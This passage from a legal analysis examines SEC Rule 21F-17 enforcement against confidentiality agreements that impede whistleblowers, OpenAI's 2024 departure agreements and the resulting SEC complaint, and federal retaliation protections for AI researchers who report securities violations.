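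Critics find this use of the rule strange. Mondaq's *Has The SEC Put The Proverbial Horse Before The Cart?* questions how a statement about the past can stop anyone from talking to the SEC. Such a statement can't undo a report, but it puts pressure on someone who has made one and may need to continue talking to the agency. That person has to lie, reveal the report or give up the pay. An employee who hasn't reported anything also learns that the company would like to know about reports.

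### Settlements with customers

J.P. Morgan Securities had customers sign confidential releases when it settled complaints about their accounts. The releases let customers answer the SEC's questions but did not let them contact the agency on their own initiative, as the National Law Review's *SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Increased Penalties for Violations of Whistleblower Rule* explains. At least 362 customers signed between 2020 and 2023. The $18 million penalty works out to almost $50,000 per customer, fifty times the rate in Foot Locker.

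AI companies also make agreements with people they don't employ, such as contractors who test models and investors who settle a dispute. Debevoise tells companies to check employment contracts, consulting agreements, equity agreements and tender offer documents. The last two are easy to overlook at an AI company, where employees may have to sign new terms each time they get a chance to sell shares.

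### How often the SEC acts

The SEC lists 34 actions for impeding whistleblower reports between April 2015 and January 2025, 12 of them from 2024. Sanjay Wadhwa, an SEC enforcement official, explained the 2024 increase by saying that "for a while there was better compliance, but then things slipped". The settlement with Foot Locker in May 2026 was the first of its kind in sixteen months and the first under Paul Atkins as chairman.

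Debevoise reads the case as a sign that staff will still pursue clear violations, though less often. That seems right, but one small case about agreements that ended in 2024 is weak evidence. When the SEC announced its results for 2026, it stressed fraud, market manipulation and the size of the harm to investors, and an unused clause in a departure agreement does not rank high on any of these.

A fine of $1,000 per agreement is unlikely to worry a large AI company. With 500 departing employees, the company would owe $500,000, which is less than many individual researchers hold in equity and too little to earn anyone a whistleblower award. The company may worry more about having to write to every former employee to say that the old promise does not bind them.

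### A bad clause and a better one

Suppose the researcher who knows about the failed safety test receives this text on the last day of work:

> I will not disclose Company information to any third party without the Legal Department's written consent, or make any statement that could harm the Company's reputation. I confirm that I have filed no complaint about the Company with any agency. Nothing here stops me from cooperating with a government investigation, but I will tell the Company at once if an agency contacts me, and I give up any money I would receive as a result of the investigation. If I break these promises, I lose my vested equity.

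It looks moderate, and it even has a carve-out. Nearly every phrase is a problem.

| Wording | Defect | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| "without the Legal Department's written consent" | The researcher needs permission to contact the SEC | KBR |
| "any statement that could harm the Company's reputation" | A truthful tip would break the promise | NeuStar |
| "I have filed no complaint" | Someone who has reported must lie, reveal it or refuse to sign | CBRE |
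| "cooperating with a government investigation" | The researcher can answer questions but perhaps not start the conversation | J.P. Morgan |
| "tell the Company at once" | The company learns who is talking to the SEC | Activision |
| "give up any money that results" | The researcher loses any award | Foot Locker |
| "I lose my vested equity" | A heavy penalty backs all the other promises | Brink's, NeuStar |

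The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements alleged several of the same defects. A company that wanted to keep its secrets and obey the rule could write this instead:

> I will keep the Company's confidential information secret. Nothing in this agreement, or in any other agreement or policy of the Company, limits my right to report a possible violation of law to the SEC or another government agency, to give it information and documents, or to answer its questions. I can do this on my own initiative, without the Company's consent and without telling the Company before or afterwards. I can accept a government whistleblower award. The Company will not withhold or cancel my pay or equity, or exclude me from a sale of shares, because I have done any of these things.

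The reference to other agreements and policies prevents the kind of conflict between documents that got Guggenheim into trouble. The company should still remove the bad clauses elsewhere, because an employee may never compare the documents. It can add a non-disparagement clause if the same exceptions clearly apply to it. It can also add the exception for lawyers' confidences, but should state it narrowly, since a warning about "privileged material" might frighten a researcher who has never given or received legal advice.

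The sentence about awards is needed even when the text already protects the right to report, as the Foot Locker case shows. The company's agreements allowed employees to file a charge with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but the next sentence took away any award. A general carve-out for reporting therefore doesn't undo a waiver of awards. In the SEC's view, such a waiver defeats the purpose of the programme, because Congress chose to encourage reports by paying for them. The researcher could still report, but would have to risk a career with no prospect of an award.

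A second notice belongs in the agreement for a different reason. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects a disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or its lawyers' fees from that person under the Act. In plain words the notice could read:

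> Federal law protects me from liability under trade secret law if I disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit.

This notice covers suspected violations of any law, while Rule 21F-17 covers only possible securities law violations. But the notice is also narrower than the rule, because the immunity applies only to trade secrets, which are just part of a company's confidential information, and does not stop a claim for breach of contract.

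### What a company can still forbid

Peirce noted that the rule "by its plain terms applies only to communications with the Commission". A company can comply with it and still forbid a former researcher to give the failed test results to a newspaper, a university or a group that studies AI safety, even if the results prove securities fraud. The researcher would break the contract by sending a journalist the same file that they could send to the SEC without breaking any enforceable promise.

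The KBR carve-out extended to every federal agency and to Congress, and many companies have copied its breadth. The rule requires only an exception for the SEC, so an AI company could write one that doesn't cover a regulator that deals with dangerous technology. Other laws might protect an employee who reported to that regulator, but this rule would not.

Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an unlawful agreement may go unchallenged if the agency is busy with other work. But someone the company sues can use the rule in their defence. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a federal court in California let a bank's former internal auditor argue that the law's protection of whistleblowers defeated the bank's claim that he had broken his confidentiality agreement. The Securities Exchange Act also voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules, which gives a former employee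 another argument. These defences help most once a case is under way and are less useful to someone who wants to know, before speaking, whether the company will sue.

### Did the SEC have the power to make the rule?

The lawyer Keith Bishop calls the rule "outrageously broad" in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*. His main argument, in *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (National Law Review, 2024), is based on the text of Section 21F. The statute's ban on retaliation applies to employers, whereas the SEC's rule forbids any person to impede a whistleblower. The word "impede" does not appear in the statute, and Bishop thinks it could cover almost anything.

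Collector's Coffee made a similar argument and lost. In July 2021 Judge Marrero held that the statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information, and so does not limit the term to employees. He considered the statute's purpose as well as its wording, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*. Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, reports in *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule* that he found the rule "necessary and appropriate" to carry out Section 21F. He also rejected a claim that the rule violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech.

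The agreements in Judge Marrero's case expressly barred investors from going to the SEC, and the company had sued to enforce them. His ruling is good authority for similar cases, but it gives less support for applying the rule to an award waiver that nobody enforced, in a contract that expressly allowed reports. Marrero is a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow his ruling.

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The National Law Review describes an early effect on the SEC. In *SEC v. Amah*, in 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a finding of liability because the trial judge seemed to have accepted the SEC's view of who counts as an investment adviser without checking it. The appeals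 court sent the question back and did not say that the SEC was wrong.

Other SEC rules have survived court challenges. Law360's *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright* (2025) covers a decision that upheld the agency's cap on fees at stock exchanges. Neither that case nor *Amah* concerned whistleblowers, so they show only that the outcome depends on the statute involved.

The SEC has a fairly strong legal basis for Rule 21F-17 because Congress authorised it to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to implement Section 21F. *Loper Bright* accepts that Congress can give an agency this kind of discretion, and a judge would then ask whether the rule stays within the limits of that discretion. A programme that pays people for tips would hardly work if companies could use contracts to prevent them. Judge Marrero's reasoning also did not rest on deference to the SEC alone.

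A challenger to Rule 21F-17 would have a useful precedent in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. The SEC's rules had extended Section 21F's ban on retaliation to employees who reported only inside their company. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected that extension because the statute defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Rule 21F-17 also protects people who haven't reported anything yet. The SEC can answer that the rule doesn't give those people a whistleblower's remedies and only protects their ability to report to the agency. This seems persuasive for a clause that blocks reports, but less so for a waiver of whistleblower awards or a statement about past complaints, where the SEC has to argue that a weaker incentive or an awkward question amounts to an obstacle.

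A company would have to fight the SEC to find out, and most prefer to settle. Foot Locker would have spent far more than $148,000 on an appeal. It could still dispute the SEC's findings in public after settling, because four days earlier the agency had dropped its long-standing demand that settling companies not deny its findings.

### Do these agreements keep people silent?

The SEC's case for acting on wording alone depends on the idea that clauses change what people do even when they are unenforced or unenforceable. Its orders offer little evidence of this, except in the NeuStar case, where the agency found that the clause had kept at least one former employee from communicating with the SEC.

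Better evidence comes from workplaces in general. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, compares employees' reviews on the job site Glassdoor in California, Illinois and New Jersey with reviews elsewhere. After those three states stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work, reviews there became more negative. Employees had apparently been holding back criticism, which gave job seekers too favourable a picture of bad employers and gave good ones too little credit.

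A clear weakness of the study here is that Glassdoor reviews differ from reports to the SEC. A review is anonymous, takes a few minutes and usually concerns pay or managers, while a report to the SEC is a signed accusation of lawbreaking. An NDA might not deter someone willing to make such an accusation, or it might deter them far more because the stakes are higher. The three state laws also followed the #MeToo movement, which encouraged people everywhere to speak about harassment. Comparing these states with others removes much of that effect, but perhaps not all of it if the movement was stronger in the states that changed their laws.

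Research on non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival, suggests that unenforceable terms can still affect behavior. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of more than 11,000 American workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to leave for a competitor, even in states whose courts would not enforce the clause. Workers who sign may differ from those who don't in ways that a survey misses. But the finding fits what specialists told GAO about NDAs, that people obey them without knowing whether a court would enforce them.

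AI researchers are paid more than most of the workers in these studies, so they can more easily afford a lawyer to tell them that a clause is void. But they also have more to lose if the lawyer is wrong or the company excludes them from its next share sale.

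## What did OpenAI's departure agreements say, and what came of the 2024 complaint?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees they had to sign a contract to keep equity they had already earned. The contract banned them from ever criticising the company and from telling most people what they had signed. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) broke the story on May 17, and within a week OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism. That summer the public learned that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. As of December 6, 2026, the SEC had published no order or statement about the agreements.

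### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI is a private company, and in 2024 its employees held their equity as units in a holding company. Many earned more from these units than from their salaries, according to a thread by the journalist Kelsey Piper, reproduced in the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. They could sell the units only at tender offers run by OpenAI.

OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee an exit letter and a contract called a General Release, both of which were leaked. According to the letter, the employee was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units.

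An employee who signed the release promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date, made no exception for true statements, and also covered criticism of the company's directors, staff and investors. The employee agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser and close family, but would be liable if any of those people disclosed them.

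The employee could not disclose confidential information without written consent from the chief operating officer, and the contract defined that information so broadly that it included staffing, policies and "philosophies". They had to return every company document and waived any legal claim for retaliation, as far as the law allows.

In return, the employee would keep only the units that had already vested. OpenAI could still take those units back, and recover its legal costs, if it later proved a breach, so an employee could lose their equity by criticising the company years after signing.

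Vox, the news site that published Piper's reports, found that the holding company's documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Other clauses let OpenAI decide who could take part in a tender offer.

### How the pressure worked

The papers that OpenAI employees signed when they joined required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their units. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given this requirement much thought. A general release is normally just an agreement to give up legal claims, so even a careful reader might not have expected it to contain other terms.

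Employees received the full contract when they left. In two cases Vox reviewed, it expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study it, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI told them that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed under this pressure.

After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. In new papers, it warned him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the units but have no way to sell them. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

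With a good lawyer and plenty of time, a departing employee might have been able to avoid the restrictions. One commenter on the forum post noticed that the onboarding paperwork required a general release, but apparently not OpenAI's version of it, so a departing employee could perhaps have sent the company a plain waiver of claims and kept both the equity and the right to speak. Another post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, argued that the ban on criticism was unenforceable because contract law generally does not let one side add a surprise term without giving something new in return. Its author had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ.

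The leaked release supports that argument because it offered only equity the employee had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the units always depended on signing a release. The dispute would then have been about whether a "general release" can include a lifelong promise not to criticise. Few people would want to risk their savings on that question in private arbitration, with only a week to decide.

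### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 because, he told Vox, he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Under his departure papers, he would lose that equity after sixty days unless he agreed never to criticise the company publicly. He refused to sign, with no assurance that OpenAI would relent.

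An SEC award would have been poor compensation for a loss of that size. To award a whistleblower $2 million, the SEC would have to collect $20 million from the company at the minimum share of 10 per cent, or about $6.7 million at the maximum of 30 per cent.

The comparison looks worse once the odds of receiving an award are included. About 15 per cent of the claimants whose cases the SEC decided in the 2025 fiscal year received one. At those odds, an award would have to be about $13.5 million to offset a guaranteed loss of $2 million. Even if the SEC paid out the maximum share of the money it collected, it would have to collect about $45 million to fund that award. Someone with strong first-hand evidence should have better odds than the average claimant, but most tips never lead to a decision on an award.

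Someone whose only evidence was the contract would also have needed the penalty to exceed $1 million, the threshold for a whistleblower award. That would require more than 1,000 people to have signed at the $1,000 per agreement that Foot Locker paid, but only about 20 at the rate J.P. Morgan Securities paid. A departing employee could not have known which rate the SEC would apply to OpenAI.

An employee could legally sign the agreement, keep their equity and still send the SEC evidence of securities fraud, because no contract can lawfully prevent that. But OpenAI threatened in the agreement to take back the equity of anyone who disclosed confidential information, and an employee without a lawyer might well have believed that this covered reports to the SEC.

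Kokotajlo had a different problem because he wanted to warn the public. Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC, so it would not have freed him to speak publicly if he had signed. The SEC also doesn't pay people for warning that a technology is dangerous. The law therefore offered him almost nothing to offset the possible loss of his $2 million in equity, which he kept only because OpenAI relented.

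### OpenAI gives way

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on May 18, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Business Insider reported that he confirmed the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He also said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

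Four days later, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's papers, which included the powers over vested equity, on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed the exit letter. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman's signature on a long corporate document doesn't prove that he read every clause. He may also be right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, but the company would rarely have needed to if the threat to cancel them made most people sign. The emails to departing employees show that staff were using the threat that same spring, so at least part of the company knew about it.

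OpenAI went further on May 22, saying in a statement to Vox, which Quartz also reported, that it would never take away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". That commitment covered people who, like Kokotajlo, had not signed. OpenAI also said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. It said it was "incredibly sorry" that it had not changed the language earlier.

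OpenAI was vaguer about the right to sell. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and added, "we don't expect that to change". Vox noted that this fell short of a commitment never to exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

### Did the release reach everyone?

In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about who was still bound by the agreements, former employees compared the emails OpenAI had sent them. Some emails said that the company did "not intend to enforce the Agreement" at all, while others lifted only the bans on disparagement and on recruiting OpenAI's staff. One recipient doubted that such an email had legal force. The leaked release gives some support for this, because it could be changed only by a document both sides signed. Even so, OpenAI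 would find it very hard to sue someone for relying on its written promise.

A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 was free to criticise the company, but because of the secrecy clause he thought he might breach his contract by telling anyone that he had once been bound. He wrote to OpenAI for permission, and the company gave it. Others may have stayed quiet for the same reason, which made it difficult for outsiders to tell who was free to speak. The post therefore asked people who could speak to say so, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. It raised particular concern about at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations, since the public relies on such people to judge AI companies independently.

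Piper replied that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released people widely. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, and all of them later told her they had been released, which many others confirmed. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, except people with mutual agreements, such as the co-founder Ilya Sutskever. This is good evidence that OpenAI released ordinary staff, but the exception matters because people senior enough to obtain a mutual agreement are likely to know more about the company than most.

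The extent to which the clause silenced people is less certain. One former employee, who later became involved with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had signed the release but could not recall the financial risk ever affecting a decision. They had assumed the release did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought confidentiality agreements held people back more, because those agreements already barred any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company.

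If that is right, OpenAI's reform was narrower than it looked, because former employees could now call the company reckless but still could not publish a test result that would prove it. OpenAI continued to enforce its rules on sensitive information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in October 2026 about three researchers the company had dismissed.

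### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that their contracts kept them from speaking openly about the dangers they saw. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build human-level AI.

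The signers of the open letter wanted AI companies to let employees warn the public as well as regulators, which the SEC had no power to require. The complaint to the SEC had a narrower aim and a firmer legal basis. No public evidence connects the signers to the complaint.

### What is known about the complaint

The complaint is not public, but the public has seen a letter of July 1, 2024, from the lawyer Stephen Kohn to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. The Washington Post revealed the letter on July 13. Whistleblowers had given a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office shared it with other news organisations on July 15.

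Kohn wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers and referred to a formal complaint already filed with the SEC, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. There may have been only one whistleblower, although headlines used the plural. The complaint included copies of agreements, but outsiders don't know which ones, who had signed them or when.

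To qualify for an award, a whistleblower has to file a formal complaint on Form TCR within thirty days of first giving the SEC the information, according to court papers in John Doe's case, *Exhibits to Doe Application for Extension to File Cert* (2026), so a letter to the chairman would not be enough.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four violations that Kohn alleged. The first was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The others were that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, could not disclose agreements that themselves broke securities law, and had to give up the payments Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

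Kohn asked the SEC to investigate and to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained an NDA. He also wanted the company to tell past and present employees that they could report violations confidentially, and to pay a fine even if it had since corrected its contracts. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the agreements, which he sometimes called "prior NDAs", were still in effect.

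These requests closely followed what the SEC had required of KBR, and Foot Locker's later penalty showed that correcting a contract does not rule out a fine. Kohn's broader argument was weaker because it relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order telling federal agencies to reduce the risks of AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Rule 21F-17 never depended on that order, and it bars any company, whether or not it works on AI, from using a clause that impedes reports.

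### Do the allegations match the contract?

Kohn described contracts that people signed to obtain employment, severance payments and other financial benefits, but he did not say which contract each allegation concerned. The leaked release covers only departures and offered no severance pay, so his reference to severance may concern other documents. The release does contain wording relevant to all four allegations, and the SEC has penalized other companies for similar clauses.

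The allegation about consent looks the strongest. KBR and Brink's both paid penalties for requiring employees to get permission before disclosing company information. OpenAI's release required written consent from the chief operating officer, and that paragraph made no exception for government agencies. An earlier paragraph did, stating that nothing in the release prevented the employee from "filing any charges with, giving information to, or fully participating in" proceedings before a state or federal agency.

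OpenAI could argue that this sentence solves the problem, but the exception would not obviously apply to the separate confidentiality agreement that employees had signed on joining. The release kept that agreement in force, describing it as "unaffected by this Agreement". If the joining agreement had no exception of its own, it would have prohibited departing employees from making a report that the release allowed. The SEC penalised Guggenheim for a similar conflict.

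Unlike NeuStar's non-disparagement clause, OpenAI's did not name the SEC among the bodies to which employees could not complain. It also preserved any "protected rights" that employees cannot sign away. Reporting fraud to the SEC is one of those rights, but the wording helps only employees who already know that. This wording and the general permission to file charges make the non-disparagement allegation weaker than the one about consent. Kohn was correct, however, that the clause itself contained no exception for the SEC.

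Kohn compared the secrecy OpenAI required about its release to J.P. Morgan's confidential settlements, which let customers answer the SEC's questions but not approach it. OpenAI's release likewise let employees reveal its terms when the law required it. Unlike the J.P. Morgan settlements, as the SEC described them, it also made an exception for rights that nobody can waive. An employee who wanted to send the SEC a copy of the release would have had to work out whether that exception overrode the duty to keep it secret "now and forever."

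The release let employees take part in government investigations but had them waive "any further monetary or other recovery from OpenAI" for doing so. This resembles the clauses for which the SEC penalised BlueLinx and Foot Locker, but it covers only recovery from OpenAI, and the SEC pays whistleblower awards out of its own fund. Another paragraph waived money that an agency might win "on Employee's behalf", which better describes a discrimination claim than an SEC case. That paragraph names the federal agencies for job discrimination and labour relations, but not the SEC. A careful lawyer could conclude that employees could still collect an SEC award, but most employees would probably think they had given it up. The SEC could argue that a clause with that effect impedes reports.

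The release also required employees to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly if a court or agency ordered them to disclose something, a defect that is not among Kohn's four. An employee who received an SEC subpoena would have had to tell OpenAI. Activision's clause was broader, since it applied whenever an agency made contact about a complaint.

Based on this text, the SEC could reasonably have brought a case, and most companies in OpenAI's position would have settled. If OpenAI had contested the case, it would have had better arguments than KBR did, because its contract at least mentioned the right to go to a government agency. The outcome might depend on the joining agreement, which the SEC may have among the complaint's exhibits.

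### What OpenAI told the senators

Later in July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* connects their questions about employee agreements with the SEC complaint. Much of the letter (Schatz, Luján and colleagues, *Letter to OpenAI*) dealt with other things, and it ended with a request for documents on how the company would meet its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration.

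The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also wanted it to remove any other provisions that "could be used to penalize employees who publicly raise concerns", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*.

In his July 31 reply, Kwon promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, against current or former employees, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI also said employees had ways to raise concerns about its safety practices. Internal channels can fix a problem quickly if managers listen, but they do not replace access to the SEC, which matters most when managers are misleading investors.

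OpenAI's promises directly addressed only one of Kohn's four allegations, the one about criticism. Its public statement in May did not mention consent to disclose information, secrecy about the agreements or whistleblower awards. Former employees who received the broadest emails could feel reassured on all of these points, because OpenAI had told them it would not enforce the agreement at all.

Grassley (2024) asked more pointed questions on August 1, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI staff and requested records. He wanted copies of any revised agreements by August 15. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. This was a sensible test of the allegation about consent, but a low number would be hard to interpret, because employees might have known they didn't need permission or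 been afraid to ask.

His last question was how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how each had ended. OpenAI could answer this, but the SEC would not even confirm that it had received a complaint. A spokesperson told Law360 that the agency never discusses whether a tip exists.

### What the SEC has done since

The SEC was already looking into OpenAI for another reason. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the agency sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023, after the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Altman soon returned, but the SEC kept seeking records from current and former officials and directors.

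That inquiry began before the whistleblower complaint and concerned what investors had been told, so it is not evidence that the SEC acted on the complaint. But it does make the agreements look worse, because OpenAI was pressing departing employees to agree to stay silent in the spring of 2024, only months after the SEC had begun asking whether it had misled investors. A former employee with relevant evidence could lawfully have taken it to the SEC, but might not have known that from reading the contract.

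No penalty, settlement or public statement by the SEC over OpenAI's agreements was known as of December 6, 2026. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies such as Monolith, so OpenAI's private status does not explain this. The agency has not abandoned the rule either. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) listed the Foot Locker case among that month's most important.

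The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and need not announce that it has dropped one, so its silence does not mean it found the agreements lawful. Staff may instead have decided that the exceptions in the contract made the case weak, or that OpenAI had already done enough. They may also never have opened an investigation because they had more urgent work. Even the people who filed the complaint may not know what happened to it.

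An investigation could also still be open. Foot Locker's penalty came more than two years after the company began removing its clause. Federal law generally gives the SEC five years to seek a civil penalty, so it has until spring 2029 for an agreement signed in spring 2024.

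## Who is protected from being fired, and does it matter whether the company is listed?

A company that can't lawfully stop an employee from talking to the SEC can still fire that employee. Whether federal law then offers a remedy depends mostly on whom the employee told and whether the company is listed. Telling a manager about a fraud can be enough at a listed company, but an employee of a private company must normally have told the SEC. Neither rule protects someone for telling an outside safety group, which became an issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers around October 1, 2026.

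### The two federal laws

| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Section 21F |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Listed companies, subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and some contractors | Any employer, listed or private |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, someone at the company with power to investigate, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
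| What it must concern | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or fraud on shareholders | A possible violation of federal securities law |
| Where to claim | The Department of Labor, then federal court if it makes no final decision within 180 days | Federal court |
| Deadline | 180 days | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, and never more than ten |
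| Remedies | The job back, lost pay, other losses and legal fees | The job back, double the lost pay and legal fees |
| Can the employer force arbitration? | No | Yes, according to two federal appeals courts |

The 180-day deadline is easy to miss because a dismissed employee may spend months looking for work or negotiating severance before seeing a lawyer. The longer deadline is awkwardly worded, so a cautious employee would plan on three years.

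In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress banned forced arbitration of Section 806 claims but not of Section 21F claims. Appeals courts in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019) therefore let employers send Section 21F claims to arbitration if the employee had agreed to it in advance. At a private AI company, Section 21F is usually the only federal claim available, so a retaliation dispute may never reach open court.

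A fired AI researcher may lose unvested equity worth far more than the double back pay available under Section 21F. Someone who earns $400,000 a year and finds a similar job after three months has lost $100,000 in pay, which Section 21F doubles to $200,000. Section 806 provides all the relief needed to make the employee whole, which is a good argument for counting the equity. It is less clear that "back pay" under Section 21F includes it.

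### Why the SEC has to hear first

Paul Somers, a vice president at the listed property company Digital Realty Trust, said it fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He missed the 180-day deadline for a Section 806 claim, so he sued under Section 21F instead. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because he had not reported to the SEC.

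The Court accepted that an employee who reports to both the SEC and a manager can sometimes recover even if the employer knew only about the internal report. This requires another law, such as section 806, to protect the internal report, and section 806 usually does not apply at private companies. A private-company employee fired after reporting to both would probably have to show that the employer acted because of the SEC report, which is hard if the employer did not know about it. The secrecy that protects a whistleblower's identity can therefore weaken a later retaliation claim.

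### When a contractor's staff are covered

Mutual funds are listed in the sense used here, but they usually have no employees, and private firms run them. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran the Fidelity funds and alleged that they faced retaliation for raising concerns about how the funds were run. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that section 806 protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. The dissenting justices warned that the ruling could protect even a babysitter working for someone employed by a listed company.

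Lower courts have looked for a limit on when contractors' employees are protected. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee of a private marketing firm complained that it was overcharging its listed client, the drug company Merck. A federal judge dismissed the employee's retaliation claim, reasoning that Congress wanted to stop contractors from helping listed companies deceive shareholders, not from cheating those companies.

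### What the employee has to prove

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS then dismissed him, and a jury found in his favour under section 806. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray needed to prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whistleblowers do not have to prove retaliatory intent under section 806.

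Under that ruling, an employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee without the report. A manager who bears no grudge can still break the law, for example by moving a whistleblower to another job because the manager thinks the whistleblower would be happier there.

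In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the same appeals court voted two to one to set aside the verdict again and order a new trial. It did so because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision. The majority said the report had to have actually played a part.

Section 21F lacks the "contributing factor" wording, so an employee who sues under it may have to prove more.

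### Four people with the same evidence

In the earlier example, a researcher knows that executives lied to investors about a failed safety test. If the developer is private and the researcher tells only a manager before the company fires them, neither federal law is likely to help. The researcher could argue under section 806 that the developer is a contractor of a listed customer, but after *Gibney* that argument looks weak unless the customer's own shareholders were being deceived.

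California protects whistleblowers who report inside their company or to the government, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, which studies AI law (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A researcher in San Francisco may therefore have a state claim that a colleague in another state would lack.

If the same researcher writes to the SEC before the company acts, Section 21F protects them from retaliation for that report. The award rules give employees 120 days after an internal report to go to the SEC, but this period protects only the award. During it, a private company can fire an employee who has not yet written to the SEC without breaking Section 21F. At a private company, it is therefore safer to report to the SEC in writing before speaking to the manager.

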